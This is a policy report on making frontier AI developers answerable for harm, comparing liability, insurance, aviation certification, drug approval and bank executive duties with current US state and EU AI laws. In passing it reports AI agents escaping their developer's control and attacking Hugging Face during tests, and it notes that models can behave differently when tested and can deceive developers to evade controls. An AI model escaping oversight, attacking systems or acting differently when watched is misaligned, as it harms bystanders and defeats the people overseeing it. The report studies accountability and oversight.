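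Trout came to think that lack of money isn't the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion. He hopes insurers, who aren't racing to build the next model, will offer a more cautious opinion. They would bring long experience of rare disasters to companies whose founders tend to be optimists.

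### What insurers cover now

Most developers' existing insurance doesn't mention AI. A technology policy might pay if an AI agent put a bug in a customer's code, and a general liability policy might pay if a robot injured someone. Insurance brokers told Trout that they expect these policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far. When a policy is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

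Insurers learned how expensive that ambiguity can be in the 2010s, when some discovered that their ordinary property policies covered computer attacks. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack disabled computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war and Western governments had blamed Russia for the attack. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023.

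Many insurers are now explicitly excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Others sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered to pay when an AI product performs worse than its maker promised. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. These policies could encourage companies that make everyday AI products to be more careful, but they mainly cover errors that happen often enough for insurers to price.

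Catastrophes remain almost entirely uninsured. Existing policies nearly always exclude acts of war, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure such as power grids. They also limit the payment for a single mistake. If a policy has a limit of $5 million per claim and one error exposes the data of 100,000 customers, the insurer pays at most $5 million, however many customers sue. Anthropic has said that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover catastrophes.

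### The lesson from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, and it is discouraging. It covers intrusions that change as quickly as AI does, and its supporters hoped insurers would force companies to improve their security. Trout cites 2025 work by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the security researcher Josephine Wolff, who found that insurers had reduced companies' liability while increasing the risk of harm. The insurers hired lawyers to manage the response to an attack, and the lawyers hid damaging information.

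A liability insurer can save money by preventing accidents or by winning lawsuits, and winning lawsuits may be cheaper. An insurer facing a large claim might well have told OpenAI not to publish its candid report on the Hugging Face attack. Trout proposes strict liability, which would give the insurer less to gain from hiding evidence of carelessness. That would help, but the insurer could still dispute whose model caused the harm, and would want to keep any evidence about that private too. A law that made insurance compulsory should probably also require companies to report incidents, whatever their insurers advise.

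### Could the government insure the rest?

Governments already act as insurers of last resort, because they usually step in after a disaster even if they never promised to. Trout has argued that the American government should acknowledge this role and charge AI developers for it in advance. Each developer would pay a premium, based on the risk its models pose, for disasters that private insurers can't cover, and the money could fund safety research. In the earlier example, the premium would be $10 million. For a model with a 1% chance of causing the same catastrophe, it would be $10 billion, which might persuade the developer not to release the model.

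This scheme needs the same uncertain probability as Weil's, but it avoids two problems with his. The government would collect the premium even if no warning shot ever happened, and the developer would know the cost before the release. The premium would also be useful against disasters that left nobody to compensate, because it works as a tax on risk.

Governments tend to charge too little for insurance. America's national flood insurance programme undercharged many homeowners in flood-prone areas for decades, and Congress cancelled $16 billion of its debt in 2017. Since 2002 the federal government has also shared insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks without charging them in advance. AI developers would lobby for similar terms. Michigan's experience with fuel tanks suggests that companies take less care when a public fund doesn't charge careless ones more.

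Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), suggested making developers alone liable, up to a limit and without proof of fault, for a defined set of severe AI accidents. He argued that the limit would make their liability insurable and keep premiums affordable, and that society would lose out if high premiums discouraged useful AI. Weil objects that a cap like the one on nuclear liability makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so a regulator can require it even when the owner's liability is limited. Nobody can write equivalent rules for the most capable AI models, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the largest accidents.

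### Liability or regulation?

Steven Shavell, who developed the standard analysis of judgment-proof companies, also wrote the standard comparison of liability with safety regulation. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four criteria for choosing between them.

| Criterion | Which it favours | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Liability if the company does, regulation if the government does | Developers know more about their models, though often not enough |
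| Can the company pay for the harm? | Regulation if it can't | It can pay for most accidents, but not for a catastrophe |
| Could it escape a lawsuit? | Regulation if it could | Often, especially when a criminal uses the model or the victim is abroad |
| What does each system cost to run? | Usually liability, because courts act only after harm | Lawsuits would be expensive, and a regulator would have few companies to inspect |

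The criteria favour liability for some harms and regulation for others. If a company's agent breaks into a known victim's server and does $10 million of damage, liability works fairly well. The developer can pay, it knows more than any official about how to prevent the next break-in, and the victim knows whom to sue. For a catastrophe, the second and third criteria strongly favour regulation. Shavell expected that using both would often be best. Van der Merwe and colleagues hold a similar view, but would choose regulation if they could have only one.

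Weil would put liability first. His proposal for punitive damages is meant to get around the second criterion by charging a company for the catastrophe while it can still pay. He also argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Unlike a strict safety rule, strict liability doesn't need political agreement before anyone is hurt, because a company that is right to think its model safe will rarely have to pay. This argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents but less so for punitive damages, because a jury would have to settle the disagreement over catastrophic risk to calculate them.

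He admits that liability can't address some dangers. If a developer publishes a powerful model and its rivals respond by carelessly rushing out their own, nobody could successfully sue the first developer for harm the rivals' models cause. A company might also move to a country with weaker rules, and victims elsewhere would then struggle to collect damages from it.

*Litigating Catastrophe* adds that lawsuits can make a catastrophe more likely. They tend to help when no regulator is dealing with the danger, the defendant is creating it, and the case concerns its underlying cause, but may do harm otherwise. By that reasoning, a suit against OpenAI over its escaped agents could be useful, while one against an outside laboratory that tests models for dangerous abilities might only discourage testing.

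### Would it crush small developers, or come too late?

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, argues that different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil replies that strict liability sets no list of requirements that could vary by state, so a company has the same task everywhere, which is to make its model safe enough to be worth the risk of paying for its accidents.

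That answers the complaint about paperwork better than the one about size. A start-up that had to buy insurance would pay for inspections, and a large company could spread that cost over far more customers. The burden depends on what the law requires. Under Weil's plan, the amount of insurance would rise with a model's dangerous abilities, so a small company with a modest model might need little or none, while one with a very dangerous model might find no insurer and be unable to release it. The Texas bonding rule mostly drove out oil producers with poor records, but insurers lack the experience with AI to tell a careful start-up from a careless one and might refuse both, leaving fewer developers in control of the most capable models.

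One objection to liability is that a tort case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, while developers release new models every few months. Weil agrees that waiting for judges to develop the rules would take too long, and wants legislatures to set them in advance. Companies would then act on the payments they expected, long before any court ordered one. A founder who was sure his model was harmless wouldn't expect to pay anything, which is one reason Weil wants insurance to be compulsory. The insurer would assess the risk itself and charge for it from the day the company deployed the model.

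American legislatures have been reluctant to expand developers' liability. According to *How Should AI Liability Work?*, people have tried for years to make software developers generally liable for the harm their products cause, but most of these attempts have failed in the United States.

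## How do aviation, medicine and banking make firms and executives answer for safety?

Liability and insurance mostly make a company pay after something has gone wrong. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and banks can also act earlier. An aviation regulator can ground every aircraft of one type, a medicines regulator can refuse to let a company sell a drug, and British bank regulators can decide who may run a bank.

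### How aviation checks an aircraft

Airlines in the United States can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. Under the agency's guidance, a failure that could destroy the aircraft should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The more dangerous a possible failure, the more backup equipment and evidence the manufacturer has to provide. The aircraft's software must also meet a standard called DO-178C, which Kierans and colleagues recommend as a model for AI because it makes companies keep records that an outside auditor can follow from start to finish.

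In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft, but a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. The board can't fine anyone or write rules, but it has no approval decision of its own to defend. In 2013, after two batteries on Boeing 787s ignited, regulators grounded the aircraft for three and a half months. The board later criticised Boeing for an incomplete safety assessment and the FAA for failing to notice that it was incomplete (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020).

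Flying has become much safer under this system. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so the figures don't measure the effect of certification alone.

### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

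Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the new aircraft without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training.

The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing removed references to MCAS from pilots' manuals.

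On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the motor that MCAS was using, and they landed safely. The captain reported some warnings but not how the crew had solved the problem. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft, counteracted the software more than 20 times and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

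The FAA told pilots how to respond but let the MAX keep flying. In December it estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. The US grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

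### What delegation did to accountability

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work, and since 2005 it has let companies such as Boeing organise that work themselves. Boeing pays the employees who check its designs on the FAA's behalf. There are good reasons for this. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone, and the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

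But this put the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA in a difficult position. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which these employees knew something important about the MAX's safety and didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. Boeing had also learned that one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, long enough to be catastrophic, but its safety assessment assumed that pilots would react within a few seconds.

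The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which is harsh on both Boeing and the FAA. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, a less political source, supports the report's main finding. The office concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the process didn't make the employees doing delegated certification work independent enough.

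Delegating certification work to Boeing damaged the first step of accountability, in which the company explains itself. The FAA still had the power to question Boeing and refuse approval, but it didn't know what to ask. Delegation also gave both organisations a defence, since each could say it had complied with the rules. Once the FAA had certified the MAX, grounding it meant admitting a mistake. China's regulator had less to lose by acting first, which is a good reason to let several authorities withdraw a product independently.

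Years after the MAX crashes, in September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly for interfering with safety officials' independence, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The same month, the agency let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some newly built MAX jets, a task it had taken away from the company in 2019.

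### Who answered for the 346 deaths?

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud its regulator, the FAA, rather than with killing passengers.

| Date | What happened in the criminal case |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Prosecutors charge Boeing but agree to drop the case after three years if it pays and improves its compliance |
| January 2024 | A panel blows out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, two days before the agreement expires |
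| May 2024 | Prosecutors decide that Boeing has broken the agreement |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea deal |
| May 2025 | Prosecutors announce a new deal that requires no guilty plea |
| November 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the charge at their request |
| March 2026 | An appeals court upholds the dismissal |
| May 2026 | The court refuses to rehear the case |

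Boeing's 2021 agreement was worth about $2.5 billion, but $1.77 billion of that was compensation for airlines. Families received $500 million, and the fine was $243.6 million. Under the 2025 deal, Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million fine, give families $444.5 million, and spend $455 million on safety and compliance.

O'Connor wrote that the second deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but he said he had no power to block it. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 families supported the deal (WTOP News, *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2026). Other families spent years fighting both agreements. Their lawyer complains that the appeals court called their challenge premature in 2023 and too late in 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *A Fifth Circuit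 Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, 2026). He is not neutral, but O'Connor did find that prosecutors had broken the law by not consulting the families before the 2021 agreement. The appeals court finally said it had no jurisdiction to review the dismissal (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

The two victim funds total $944.5 million, according to AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, or about $2.7 million for each person killed. Civil juries awarded far more per victim. Swissinfo's *Boeing muss nach 737-MAX-Absturz Opferfamilie 29 Millionen zahlen* lists awards of $28.45 million in November 2025, $49.5 million in May 2026 and $29 million in August 2026. The $29 million went to the family of an Irish-born United Nations employee, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family*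 (2026). Boeing had already accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so these juries decided only how much it should pay. Most other families settled confidentially.

Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, a former chief technical pilot who had dealt with the FAA about pilot training. A jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with about $62 million in pension benefits and shares. He later paid $1 million to settle a claim that he had misled investors.

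The grounding probably hurt Boeing more than anything the courts did. By common estimates, it cost the company about $20 billion, roughly 40 times the two criminal fines combined. It also began three days after the second crash, while the criminal case took more than seven years and ended without a conviction.

### Could anyone certify or ground a frontier model?

Certifying a frontier model would require a measurable safety standard, and AI has no equivalent of aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers could list what MCAS might do wrong because it had a single function, but nobody can make a comparable list for an agent that writes software, searches networks and tries new methods when the old ones fail.

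Qualified inspectors include Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, and METR, which has investigated incidents. But few people outside the AI companies have the necessary skills, so a new regulator would be tempted to delegate work to developers' employees, as the FAA did with Boeing's. The reviews of the MAX suggest that, at a minimum, those employees should have to report every serious concern directly to the regulator, and their employer shouldn't be able to punish them for it. New laws on AI audits may provide some outside scrutiny.

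Frontier AI also lacks an independent accident board. Such a board could have investigated the whole period before the Hugging Face attack instead of only the week that OpenAI chose. Governments could create a board sooner than a certification system, because a board wouldn't need to know in advance what a safe model looks like.

Grounding would be quick for models on a developer's own servers, but it wouldn't work for open weights that people have already copied. A grounding order that applied only to products on sale would not have covered the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face.

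### Proof before sale

American drug makers have had to show that their products are safe before selling them since 1938, the year after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress also required proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence, without having to prove that the drug was dangerous.

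A company first tests a new drug in the laboratory and on animals. It must then submit the results to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the first human trial. The drug normally goes through three phases of human trials before approval.

| Stage | Usual number of people | Main question | Share of drugs that passed, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe enough to study further, and at what dose? | 52% |
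| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it work reliably, and what are its side effects? | 58% |
| FDA review | None | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 91% |

The percentages come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association. Multiplied together, they mean that about 8% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. Those that do take 10.5 years on average.

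Estimates of the cost of developing a drug vary widely. In 2016, Joseph DiMasi and colleagues put it at $2.6 billion per approved drug, including spending on failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated a median of $985 million, using public accounts instead of confidential company data.

Even large trials miss some dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA scientist estimated that it had caused at least 88,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Companies and regulators therefore keep collecting reports on drugs after approval, a stage sometimes called phase 4. Patients can still sue the makers of many approved drugs.

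### Is the delay worth it?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 proof-of-effectiveness rule for new drugs had done more harm than good. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and he found little sign that the rule had kept ineffective drugs off the market. His critics reply that the decline began before 1962 and also happened in other countries.

A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. It seems to have been a good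 idea to hire more reviewers, but probably not to rush them with deadlines.

The FDA is also held more accountable for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one. Victims and journalists can trace the harm from a dangerous drug to the decision to approve it, but people who die waiting for a good drug usually don't know that it would have saved them. That gives officials a reason to be too cautious. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, concluded that the agency should accept weaker evidence for drugs against deadly diseases with no good treatment, and demand stronger evidence for some milder conditions.

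An AI regulator would face a similar choice. Delaying a model that could speed up medical research might lead to preventable deaths, while delaying a writing assistant would do very little harm. But patients who try a risky cancer drug have to consent and mostly take the risk themselves, whereas nobody asked Hugging Face to consent. That is a reason to demand stronger proof for AI systems that can hurt bystanders.

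### Could frontier models go through trials?

An approval system for AI would put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about its model. But the developer would need a measurable outcome to prove, as in a drug trial, where researchers can count heart attacks to see whether the drug reduces them. Hilbert cites an analysis of 151 audits that found about 8% to 10% of algorithmic recommendations potentially harmful, and compares this with defect rates that bring food and drugs under federal oversight. The comparison gives the audit figure too much weight, because a bad video recommendation and a toxic medicine aren't similar harms, and measuring either doesn't help much in predicting whether an agent will attack a hospital.

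A frontier model can also behave differently in tests than in use, and its developer may change it every few weeks, whereas a drug's chemical formula stays the same. Regulators could probably deal with this by approving models for particular uses for which they can define success, such as reading X-rays. The FDA already reviews some medical AI this way. Approving a general model for everything its customers might do with it would be much harder.

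The phases of drug trials are easier to copy. A developer could show that its test environment is secure before running a dangerous model in it, then give access to a few supervised users and later to the public. The first step matters most, because the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests and internal work. No American regulator can hold back a frontier model's first test the way the FDA can hold back a drug's first human trial. An AI version would also need reports of harm after release, and Hilbert notes that no system yet tracks them.

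### Paying vaccine victims without proving fault

In the 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping-cough vaccine drove two of its three American makers out of the business. The remaining maker estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which pays people injured by covered vaccines. The money comes mainly from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease it protects against.

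People claim from the fund by bringing a case against the government in a special court. They don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless or that the vaccine had a defect. An official table lists injuries known to follow particular vaccines, and how soon they appear. If the claimant's injury is on the table and began within the stated time, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Otherwise the claimant has to prove that the vaccine caused the injury. The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings, but limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000. It also pays lawyers for reasonable claims that fail.

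By 2025 the programme had paid more than $5 billion to about 12,000 people. The law's target is a decision within 240 days, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2014 that most claims since 1999 had taken several years.

In return, manufacturers gained broad protection from lawsuits. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that people can't sue them for designing a vaccine badly. Every manufacturer pays the same tax on the same kind of dose, however careful it is, so the pressure to make safe vaccines has to come mostly from the FDA. The bargain makes sense because vaccines must pass large trials first and the public needs companies to keep making them.

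An AI fund could help the patient in the hospital case, who might otherwise spend years proving which company was careless. It would need its own table of covered losses, perhaps including those from an agent's break-in when server logs show which model was responsible. But doctors wrote the vaccine table after studying millions of doses, and nobody has comparable data on AI. If a legislature created the fund and protected developers from lawsuits in return, before regulators had found another way to hold them to account, developers would be under less pressure to prevent harm.

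### Rescuing a bank

Governments rescue large banks because a failure can stop businesses from paying their staff and cause other banks to fail. In October 2008 the American government agreed to put $125 billion into nine of the country's largest banks. Britain put £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland. It sold its last shares in 2025 and lost about £10 billion overall.

Expecting a rescue creates moral hazard, since taxpayers will bear some of the loss. *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) found that a large increase in a German bank's expectation of a rescue raised its probability of serious trouble from 6.6% to 9.4%. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) found that American banks approved for government money in 2008 and 2009 shifted towards riskier loans and investments, even though they looked safer on the measures that regulators watched.

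A government can rescue a bank's depositors without rescuing its owners or managers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the American government protected all its depositors, but shareholders lost their money and the top executives lost their jobs. This approach gives owners and managers a reason to be careful, though it gives large depositors less reason to check whether a bank is safe.

Frontier developers might expect the same help. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI chips. She quickly withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman said the company didn't want government guarantees for its data centres. If armies, hospitals and cloud companies come to depend on a few developers, a government's promise not to rescue them will be hard to believe. It could prepare by requiring each developer to plan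 how customers would keep essential services running if the developer failed, as large banks already must.

### Naming the executive

Few British bankers faced personal penalties for the financial crisis. At HBOS, a large bank that needed rescuing in 2008, the regulator punished one senior executive, Peter Cummings, whom it fined £500,000 in 2012 and banned from the industry. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had been able to avoid responsibility by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions, another example of the problem of many hands.

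Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, is meant to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. A bank must get regulators' approval for each senior manager and give the regulators a written statement of what that person is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager if they prove that he or she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original plan would have made managers prove that they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement before the regime began.

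Regulators have penalised few senior managers under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. He kept his job for another three years. A case closer to AI involved TSB, which moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, leaving many unable to use their accounts for days or weeks. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 one of them fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them properly.

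A small number of fines could mean that managers behave better or that regulators rarely catch them. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed the regime in 2020, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said individuals' behaviour had improved. This is weak evidence, because firms have a reason to please their regulator and the survey had no comparison group. Managers do at least seem to be clearer about their responsibilities. In July 2025 the government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden, which suggests it wanted to keep the idea but thought the paperwork excessive.

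### Signing the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act applies to every company listed in the United States. The chief executive and finance chief must sign each quarterly and annual report, certifying that, as far as they know, it contains no seriously misleading statement, and that they have assessed the controls meant to catch errors. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can face 20 years in prison.

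The criminal penalties under the certification rule have been hard to enforce. Richard Scrushy, who ran the health company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under it. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a $2.7 billion fraud, but a jury acquitted him in 2005. Prosecutors have seldom used the rule against chief executives since.

Conduct did change after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though partly in the wrong direction. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies became less likely to inflate their reported profits through accounting choices and more likely to do so by changing how they ran the business, such as by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study can't separate the effect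 of certification from that of the act's other rules or the publicity around Enron, but it suggests that some executives who have to vouch for a number will find another way to reach the result they want.

### Who would sign for a model?

A personal duty is probably the easiest of these ideas to apply to frontier AI, because a regulator can require a company to name a decision-maker without knowing how dangerous its models are. The regulator could make a developer state who approves training, internal use and release, and who can order a shutdown. Anthropic already has an executive responsible for its safety policy, but the company chooses that person and defines the job. No American or British regulator approves the people who run frontier developers, or can ban them from the industry for careless work on AI.

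Such a ban would be useful against a founder like Mark Zuckerberg, whom other investors can't vote out. A government with a grudge could also abuse it, so an executive would need a right to appeal to an independent court.

Signing a safety report would achieve less on its own. Auditors can recognise errors in accounts that a finance chief has signed, because accounting has detailed rules, but a chief executive who certified that a model was "safe" would be promising something nobody can define. It would be better to make executives certify facts, such as which tests the company ran, which incidents it knew about and which staff objected. A court considering California's claim that OpenAI made public only some of its losses of control could then decide whether the person who signed the report knew about the others.

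| Mechanism | What the evidence shows | Main obstacle for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation: certification, independent investigation and grounding | Flying became far safer, but delegation let Boeing's knowledge of MCAS stay inside Boeing. The grounding cost it about 40 times as much as its criminal fines | No agreed measure of a safe model, few skilled inspectors outside the companies, and no way to recall open weights |
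| Medicine: proof of safety and effectiveness before sale | About 8% of drugs that enter trials reach the market. Faster reviews saved more years of life than they cost, on one estimate | General models have no single result to test, and some of the worst failures happen before release |
| Banking: personal duties and certification for executives | Banks report better behaviour, but regulators have fined few senior managers. Some companies replaced accounting tricks with other ways to flatter profits | A regulator could name the person now, but has no settled standard for the "reasonable steps" that person should take |

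## What do laws and public promises now require of AI developers?

Recent AI laws mostly require the largest developers to write down how they manage serious risks, follow what they wrote and report certain accidents. California, New York and Illinois use the same core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A frontier developer can release a model in the United States or the European Union without the kind of regulatory approval that Boeing needs before it can sell a new type of aircraft.

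| Law | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document general-purpose models. For the most capable, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report on new models and serious incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
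| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration every two years | An office in the state's financial regulator, and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus annual registration and an annual outside audit | An auditor the company hires, the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Registration January 2027, framework and audit January 2028 |
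| California SB 813 | None for developers. The state sets criteria for approving AI auditors | California's Government Operations Agency | An auditor can lose its approval | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register and stay independent | The same agency | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | January 2029 |

The strictest duties in the three main state laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The EU's extra duties for the most capable models start at a tenth of that amount of computing.

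### What the company has to explain

In the published framework, a company explains its conduct, which is the first step of accountability. The law, which AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to describe how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it then does, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

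SB 53 doesn't say how safe a model must be, however, so a developer could write an undemanding framework, follow it and comply with the law. The failed Illinois shield bill, SB 3444, had the same weakness, though SB 53 leaves victims free to sue. SB 53 also lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer can weaken that framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

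Incident reports let people question a company about accidents they might not otherwise hear about. California's definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that the attack on Hugging Face may not have met it. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model counts if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

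Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might have had to report the attack under that clause. But the clause exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, and a court would have to decide whether a hacking test qualifies.

Amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some types of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. This kept out trivial reports, but it also excluded near misses, which are often the most useful warnings. The day before the Lion Air crash, for example, another crew survived the same MCAS failure on the same aircraft, and a rule like California's would not have required them to report it.

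The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, including serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the main model that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it. A shorter deadline only helps if the event meets the law's definition of an incident. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed copies California's definition almost word for word, so it probably wouldn't cover a breach like that one either.

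The public will learn little from the reports that companies do make. California exempts them from its public records law and, from 2027, will publish only an annual summary without names. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which are kept confidential. Secrecy is partly justified, since a detailed report could help someone repeat an attack. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell victims, so a hospital whose records disappeared might not learn the cause even if the developer had reported it to the state.

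### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An auditor can question a company and judge its conduct in ways a published framework cannot, because the auditor can see evidence the company does not publish. Illinois is the first state to require an audit. Each year, a large developer must give an outside auditor everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law, how well its internal controls work and whether the senior people in charge have enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

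The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and doesn't have to decide whether its models are safe. Even so, an auditor examining OpenAI in the spring of 2026 might have asked why staff weren't acting on warnings about its agents.

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. But an auditor that writes a harsh report could still lose the next year's contract. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators are considering how to prevent the same conflict of interest.

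*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that suggests auditors report more honestly when they are independent of the companies they audit. Factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For two years, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories polluted less.

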